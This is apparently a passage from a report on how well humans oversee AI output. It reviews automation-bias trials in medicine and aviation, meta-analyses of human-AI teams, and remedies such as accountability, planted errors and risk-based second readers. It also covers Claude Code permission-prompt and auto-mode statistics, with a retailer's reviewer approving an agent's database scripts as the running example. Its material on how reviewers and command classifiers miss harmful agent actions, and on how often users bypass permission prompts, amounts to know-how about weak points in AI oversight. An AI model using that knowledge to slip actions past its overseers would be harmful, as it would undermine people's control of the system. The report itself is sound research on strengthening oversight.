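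The clinicians made 290 errors in their 8,000 readings with AI help. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. Wang and colleagues attribute these 132 errors to automation bias. The percentage is high partly because AI help reduced the total number of errors from about 1,020 to 290.

Some of the 132 may not be automation bias, because people sometimes read the same scan differently a second time. In about 64 readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone got the answer right despite wrong advice from the AI. A fairer measure of the harm is the difference in clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI's advice on the scans it misread. They diagnosed about 77% of those scans correctly without the advice and 67% with it, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by roughly ten percentage points.

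The clinicians still did better than the AI alone, which was right on about 91% of the scans. They caught about 67% of its errors and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses, which raised accuracy to 96%. Two of the authors worked for a medical AI company, but the result supports keeping the clinicians as much as it supports using the AI.

Wrong advice misled the more experienced clinicians less often, an average of 1.6 times each over the 200 scans for the specialists and 4.5 times each for the clinicians from outside sports medicine. Clinicians were misled mostly by diagnoses with an AI confidence rating of only 25%, although the researchers had warned everyone beforehand not to rely on such diagnoses.

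In interviews afterwards with 20 of the clinicians, all denied that the AI had misled them. People who use AI agents seem similarly unaware. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, began with 12 people's accounts of everyday use and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing. The retailer therefore can't find out whether Marsh has begun to defer to the agent just by asking her.

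### Doctors who received wrong advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make their errors harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

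Physicians given error-free AI recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered recommendations. Half of the second group's cases were unaltered, so the effect on the altered cases was probably about twice the average gap, or nearly 30 points. The training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it's unknown whether the training helped.

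The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how much worse it is than none. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on mammograms, by Dratsch and colleagues, which has the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each difference comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so wrong suggestions probably did less harm than this compared with no AI.

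Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did include the missing comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had deliberately difficult conditions. The AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctor saw its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without visible suggestions and 74.6% with them.

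When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The second group couldn't have been deferring, so the cases themselves apparently led doctors and the assistant to the same mistake. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant and may reflect automation bias or chance. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, but the comparison still shows that studies shouldn't treat every shared mistake as deference. It also helps explain the testers' poor record on the classifier's misses, because a second judge often finds the same cases hard.

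### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked at what persuades a doctor to change a correct answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer with passages from its medical sources, judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

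In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI disagreed. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The AI's answer was wrong in all 48 cases, so no passage can have established it. A passage could be about the right disease but lack the fact that settled the question, and physicians often missed this.

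These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A tempting wrong answer could make a passage look more relevant and also make the physician less sure of herself, in which case the citation had less effect than it seems. Still, the result makes it risky to rely on citations instead of checking. A test report that the agent attaches to its script could have the same effect on Marsh if the test never included two people with the same name.

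Displaying the AI's reasoning may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve, or got worse, after a misleading response from a language model, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. That study's estimates are too imprecise to support more than the direction of the effect.

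Clinical knowledge gives more protection against AI errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its judgements about skin conditions in plain language. Persuasive explanations led laypeople to trust the tool whether or not it was right. People with clinical training were also affected, but much less. This agrees with the knee and mammogram results and supports requiring competence of anyone with authority to approve.

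### Good advice that doctors set aside

Reviewers can also make the result worse by rejecting correct output. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians, who had the final say, were right in 82.6%. They caught 31 of the AI's 92 wrong answers, a catch rate of about 34%, but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, a false override rate of about 10%. In the 44 cases where physician and AI both started with a wrong answer, the physician never reached the right one.

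Doctors can lose good advice in more ways when they write treatment plans, because they can leave out a recommendation without deciding to reject it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases drawn from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. In a randomised study, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

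Physicians scored modestly higher with AI than without it, but still below many AI systems working alone. They often omitted valuable recommendations from GPT-5.4, though they also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans including the omitted recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI as used. This is an upper bound, because a real physician would have to recognise which recommendations were good.

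The AI systems tested also made errors of omission, which accounted for more than 80% of their errors that could cause severe harm. A reviewer who only checks whether each line of an AI's plan is right will not notice that a necessary test is missing. To catch the omission, she has to work out independently what the patient needs, which takes longer than checking the plan and depends on the skill that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

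Earlier trials had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI again didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

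### Human–AI pairs across hundreds of experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the analysis mostly tests arrangements where a human has the final say.

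The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different scores. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A company that adopts an AI tool and keeps its staff in charge will therefore tend to see its staff improve, and may not notice that the tool would have done better without them.

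The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one research project, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People identified 81% of bird images correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own, little better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

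Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative systems and shares almost no studies with the first analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, across 1,955 results from 420 papers, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed that second comparison, and the margins of error are wide enough that the shortfall may not have grown since 2024. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. The findings agree with the earlier analysis, which people carried out by hand, so a large error in the overall pattern is less likely.

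The update also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. The newer evidence is still correlational, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways, but it lends some support to the earlier proposal that Marsh define what counts as a duplicate customer instead of judging whole scripts.

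*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* adds a second qualification. It re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that in most of them, participants had little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. Pairs did somewhat better in the studies where people were told whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Experiments without feedback may therefore underestimate how well an approver does after working with one system for a year. But this advantage depends on the approver finding out about her mistakes, and Marsh may never hear about a customer whose record disappeared.

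### Tasks where the human's final say helped

The tasks with the clearest accuracy figures fall on both sides of the line.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person decides with AI | Effect of the person, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |
| Knee scans | 87% | 91% | 96% | +5 points |
| Skin-disease questions | 71% | 88% | 83% | −5 points |
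| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |

It helps if reviewers are better than the AI on average, as in the bird study, but the knee study shows that they don't have to be. The clinicians from outside sports medicine were right 79% of the time alone, compared with 91% for the AI, and reached 95.5% with its help. Their answers on the scans that the AI got wrong made the difference. About nine of every 100 AI diagnoses were wrong, and all the clinicians together corrected six of those while changing fewer than one right diagnosis to a wrong one. In the skin study, the AI was wrong about 12 or 13 times in 100. The physicians corrected four of those answers but changed nine right answers to wrong ones.

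In the two successful tasks, people could see the evidence, such as a torn ligament or the markings on a bird, without the AI's help, so they didn't have to repeat its mistakes. They could also often avoid the AI's errors on their own. Without advice, clinicians correctly read 77% of the scans that the AI misread. The physicians in the skin study initially had the right answer to 52% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and the coding testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Paying close attention to the AI's output won't help much if the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone.

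*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) adds a case in which people helped by questioning the AI. They answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and with the language model GPT-4o they did better than the model did by itself. The paper attributes this to their skill at getting information from the AI, checking it for errors and relying on it only as much as was warranted. A reviewer can't do any of this through a permission prompt with two buttons.

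When Marsh compares dates of birth, she has the same kind of independent evidence as the clinicians. If she reads only the agent's description of its matching rule, her position is closer to that of the physicians who trusted a citation.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which an employer shouldn't do. In the earlier net-value example, a harmful script costs the retailer 100 times as much as a blocked good one. If the agent had a 2% error rate and Marsh had the same catch rate (34%) and false override rate (10%) as the physicians in the skin study, her review would make the agent's decisions less accurate overall but still leave the retailer more than $8,000 better off for every 1,000 scripts.

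## Experiments on making human review work better

Helen Marsh's review catches 34% of the harmful scripts, which is enough for it to pay for itself, but the other two-thirds still reach the live database. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers catch more, with uneven results. Some remedies that seemed sensible had no effect.

### Telling people they will answer for the result

Someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to look at more of the evidence before making it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick applied this idea to automation in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), which is still the closest test of the effect of naming an approver.

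The group's student experiments, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, used a simulated flight on a desktop computer. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response. The experimenters warned students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Missing an event that the aid did not announce counted as an omission error, and following a wrong instruction from the aid counted as a commission error. In one experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen.

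In the accountability study, researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what they had to justify. Students made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they had to answer for their speed or their joystick work. This suggests that putting Marsh's name on a script may help if her manager asks about wrong merges, but may not if he only asks how many scripts went live by Friday.

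Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published study of accountability with automation, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In that study, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced errors there too. But the researchers in these studies were present as authority figures, and nobody had measured how long the effect lasts, so it may not hold for Marsh, who will review dozens of scripts a day without her manager watching.

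Wilkins' count left out an earlier study with a less encouraging result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

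The best test with current AI also found no benefit from simply assigning responsibility. Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* reports a trial from December 2025 and January 2026 in which 96 licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they gave their own diagnosis, then saw advice from the language model GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer. A statement at the start told each group how clinicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. Physicians with full responsibility got 59.6% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group, a difference of one diagnosis in 240. With only 24 physicians in each group, the trial can't rule out a true gain or loss of about nine percentage points.

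Physicians who read that responsibility was shared equally got 49.6% right. The drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their results too poorly for chance to explain. The group that saw reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed did best, with 71.7% right. Both this group and the equal-responsibility group, which did worst, changed their diagnoses more often than the controls did, so a greater willingness to change can't be the whole explanation. Liu and Wu think the timing of the reminders prompted physicians to check when there was a reason to.

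This is one small trial, its participants knew what they had been told about responsibility, and the accuracy figures don't separate the cases where the AI was wrong. The method also doesn't catch mistakes that the physician and AI share, because the software moved on to the next case whenever they agreed.

Real consequences may affect reviewers more than a statement about them does. *Raising the Stakes* (2024), one of the few experiments to vary stakes and explanations together, found that people rejected wrong AI advice more often when the stakes were higher. The explanations did not change this effect. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment in which people forecast demand for a product, directly varies accountability for the AI's errors, but it runs until December 2027.

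How a company labels its AI may also affect how carefully people review its work. Success, a business magazine, describes an experiment that gave 1,261 managers and executives 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. The differences were small across the whole sample. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an "employee" checked Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's, and relied more on other people to catch what they missed. This result comes from one subgroup and needs repeating before anyone builds a policy on it, but the retailer loses nothing by listing its agent as software.

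### A second person

Skitka's group tested whether two people watching the same system catch more problems than one person. They gave the flying task to 48 individuals and 48 pairs. In each pair, a pilot handled the joystick and response buttons, while a co-pilot helped monitor the display and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published in an aviation psychology journal. If two partners had each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The pairs missed far more than that, and did worse than even the pessimistic version of the earlier two-reviewer calculation.

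Skitka reports that a related NASA simulation found the same errors in crews of professional pilots, although that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. The student pairs were also at a disadvantage, since the co-pilot had to do sums and only the pilot could press the buttons. More importantly, both partners looked at the same screen and used the same aid. The experiment is therefore not evidence against the EU's rule on biometric matches, which requires two people to verify the match separately. It does give reason to doubt a company's second approval when the approver opens the same page, reads the same summary and can see that a colleague has already clicked "approve".

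Skitka's group used the same experiment to test training and reminders, which cost far less than a second person. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but this had no effect. Telling people in training that they must verify every instruction didn't reliably help either. Participants who learned about the two kinds of automation error, and how to avoid them, followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those given ordinary training (2.59 on average, compared with 3.84). But they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

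This is relevant to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A line of warning text beside each score looks much like the "Verify" label. There is some evidence that a lesson on how people go wrong with automation helps, mainly by making them less likely to accept bad output. It would help Marsh less with the duplicates that the agent never listed.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

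A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. If she has to commit to her own answer beforehand, she should have something to compare with the AI's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice.

Early results were good. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people online to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions under these procedures than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but the procedures that worked best were also the ones they disliked most.

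In a harder test, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that they were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

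Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the recommendation and could revise.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The two groups performed about equally well over the whole session, but in the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so these percentages are also the share of the AI's errors that each group caught. Random guessing would have caught 50%.

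The group that judged first was about as accurate at detecting heart murmurs in its initial answers at the end as at the beginning. In the last three blocks, those initial answers were more accurate than the final answers participants gave with the AI's help, because participants gave up some correct answers.

Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. As the AI got worse, participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read that it was 96% accurate. Judging first might even increase this self-doubt, because a doctor who commits to an answer and then repeatedly sees a supposedly excellent AI disagree may conclude that she is the one making mistakes.

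Afterwards, only six of the 48 people mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had. Of these, ten had seen the AI's answer first and eight had judged first.

The trial gives stronger evidence that judging first doesn't help than that it does harm. The gap in the last block is based on 24 people in each group and ten recordings, and the test for whether the groups changed differently over time only just met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.037). Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. The drop from 90% to zero was also more abrupt than most real malfunctions, which should have made it easier to spot.

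The meal experiment may have come out differently because its participants chose between foods they knew and had no published accuracy figure to weigh against their own opinion. Liu and Wu's trial suggests another reason. All their physicians judged first, including the controls, who got only 59% right. Physicians did better when they also received a reminder at the moment of disagreement. An independent answer may be of little use unless the reviewer has a reason or a method for choosing it over the conflicting one. Marsh has a method, since she can look up the dates of birth.

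Judging first also takes longer. Marsh would have to find duplicates in a sample of records herself before reading the agent's list. Schlicker and colleagues point out that this practice might preserve skill, which could justify the time even if it catches no extra errors today.

### Sending risky cases to more readers

The largest trial of any remedy took place in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for further tests.

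About 90% of the mammograms had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the rest had two. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women, 45% fewer than the 200 under the old system. The measured reduction in reading workload was 44%.

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table's detection figures come from an earlier report on the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

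| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They are the best available count of what the readers missed. The trial recorded 82 in the group screened with AI support and 93 in the group screened without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial aimed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, with "appreciably" set at a 20% increase in interval cancers.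 It succeeded, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but its benefit is uncertain. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening round. Lund University reports that they were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Treating these early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up can't show how many.

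Even on a cautious reading, screening with AI did at least as well with little more than half the work. The trial doesn't show how much of this came from directing attention and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI group got both. Other screening studies suggest that the AI itself contributes. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective comparison, replacing one of two radiologists with AI found about as many cancers as using both. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single readers, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, and the share of women called back didn't change significantly.

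These results also suggest another way to interpret the crew study. A software reader can be as useful as a second radiologist if it misses different things from the first. The students' partners in the crew study had the same screen and the same aid as the students, and seem to have had the same lapses.

In MASAI, a trained reader examined every mammogram, including those with a score of 1, so the trial doesn't support letting low-risk work through unseen. If the retailer copied the design, Marsh would read all the scripts and a colleague would join her on the riskiest tenth. This assumes someone can score the scripts for risk. Radiology has years of images from women whose later diagnoses are on record, but the retailer has no comparable archive of scripts.

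### Explanations and questions

In most tests, an AI's explanations helped reviewers check its work less than companies often hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study in which people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately, shows why. Written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to accept its correct suggestions and less likely to reject its wrong ones. Because the reasoning made both more persuasive, it didn't help reviewers tell them apart.

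Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues attributed the failures to effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that they noticed earlier experiments had used tasks so easy that nobody needed the explanation, or explanations as hard to follow as the task itself. Their own experiments supported this view, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when they were paid more for accuracy.

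A list of merged pairs, with any conflicting dates of birth in red, would let Marsh find the father and son in seconds. She would get little from three paragraphs on the agent's matching method.

Reviewers may judge AI suggestions better when the AI asks them questions than when it explains its reasoning. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several decision aids and found that people followed correct suggestions more often, and wrong ones less often, when the AI asked them questions. Detailed reasoning from the AI hardly changed how well people told good suggestions from bad ones. Visual explanations helped a little, and asking people to reflect on their own confidence didn't help significantly. The retailer could add a question to the approval screen, such as whether any merged records show different dates of birth. Someone would have to keep changing the questions, though, because a reviewer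 who sees the same one 300 times a day will soon answer it without looking.

### Planted errors and lighter workloads

Planting known errors in the work a person reviews could keep her alert, because people search harder for things they expect to find, and could also measure her catch rate. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed the first effect in 2005 with a visual search for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

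Direct tests with people reviewing AI output are harder to find. The managers' experiment used planted errors to measure checking, and Lijo's test of a wrong error rate used them on an AI reviewer, but neither tested whether planting errors makes people more careful. Yin and colleagues' case for paying reviewers to find planted errors is theoretical. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a response to the heart-sound trial, recommends planted errors as a test for any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. It also recommends limits at which the machine must defer. Using planted errors as a test is sensible because the measurement works even if they don't make reviewers more alert.

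There is also little evidence on workload beyond the decline among Anthropic's paid testers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but did not measure how many errors each one caught. People may keep using an approach they enjoy for longer than one they resent, but it could also steer them towards the answers that are pleasant to check.

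### Cost and strength of evidence

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Cost to an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a named person that she will answer for accuracy | Helped students; no measurable effect on pilots or physicians | Almost nothing, unless fear leads to needless rejections |
| Reminders when reviewer and AI disagree | One small trial, with a large gain | Low, if the reviewer already forms her own answer |
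| Second person on the same screen | One experiment with students, no gain | Doubles the reviewers' time |
| Training about automation errors | One experiment with students; a third fewer wrong instructions followed | A few hours per person, with refreshers |
| Judging first | Results conflict; no gain in the trial with medical participants | Slower reviews |
| More readers for risky cases | Very large randomised trial in real care | Saves time, but needs a reliable risk score |
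| Explanations | Many experiments, mostly little gain | Low, though they can make errors more convincing |
| Planted errors | Plausible mechanism; hardly tested with AI output | Some reviewing time, and care to keep errors out of live systems |

The cost of an arrangement in this table is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. Appointing a named approver costs almost nothing, which may be why so many organisations do it, but there is no good evidence that it helps professionals catch a larger share of errors. The strongest evidence is for an arrangement that changed which work people saw and how many people saw it, without trying to change how responsible they felt.

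The retailer could sensibly start by showing Marsh the conflicting dates of birth, then train her on how agents fail, and then bring in a colleague for scripts that can't be undone. She and the colleague would each record a decision before seeing the other's. None of these steps has been tested in a job like hers, so the retailer would have to measure the results. To tell a catch rate of 34% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 145 planted scripts before the change and 145 after. If three of the 300 scripts Marsh sees each day were planted, reviewing all 290 would take her nearly 100 working days. At $20 a check, this would cost about $5,800, little more than the damage from one harmful script.

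## Records, audits and surveys of human review in use

The retailer may not want to plant errors in Helen Marsh's work for 100 days when its approval tool already keeps a log. Suppose the log shows that she approved 97% of last year's scripts. Records of human review in real organisations are often just an approval rate like this one. They have an advantage over experiments because the reviewers were doing real work with consequences for real people, but an approval rate is hard to interpret.

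### Reading an approval rate

Marsh's rejection rate equals e·d + (1−e)·f, where e is the agent's error rate, d is her catch rate and f is her false override rate. The log records the total but not e, d or f, so reviewers with very different catch and false override rates can produce the same 97%.

| Per 1,000 scripts | Harmful scripts | Harmful scripts stopped | Good scripts rejected | Approval rate |
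|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, perfect reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Worse agent, weak reviewer | 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Worse agent, reviewer who rejects 3% at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97% |

Other records can help show how well a person reviews scripts. If an independent audit finds that 10% of the scripts were harmful, a reviewer who rejected only 3% of all the scripts caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If a script takes two minutes to read, a reviewer who approved it in five seconds can't have read it all. The retailer should also calculate rejection rates separately for each kind of decision. Marsh might reject a third of all bulk deletions and approve everything else unread, and neither habit would be visible in her overall rate.

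### Permission prompts in Claude Code

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

The rise could mean that users had become less careful, or that the agent had become better at proposing commands they wanted. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise or say whether it counted the same way both times. Even a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The experiment in which paid testers let most dangerous commands through is better evidence that people approve without checking, although the testers had nothing at stake.

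Users reject plans more often than permission prompts, turning down 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. A plan concerns what users want, which they know better than the agent does, while a permission prompt often concerns whether a line of code is safe, which they may not know. Plans also tend to arrive before the work starts, when users have less reason to hurry. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because many rejections are probably just requests for changes, and people who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't. Still, a general reluctance to refuse the agent is unlikely to explain the 97% approval rate for permission prompts. The 39% figure also fits the earlier suggestion that Marsh should define what counts as a duplicate customer before the agent writes any code.

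The approval rate leaves out every command that the user never saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright, and that another 43% had rules nearly as broad. It also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure overstates how many people abandoned the prompts, since someone who clicked "don't ask again" may have exempted only one harmless command. More tellingly, 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether, which means the user had given up her veto before the work began.

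### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare harm under manual approval with harm under auto mode, in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks commands. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

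These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how likely the safety system is to flag each kind of session. The figures in this table are invented and based on the assumption that the system flags every harmful session.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with severe unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
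| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

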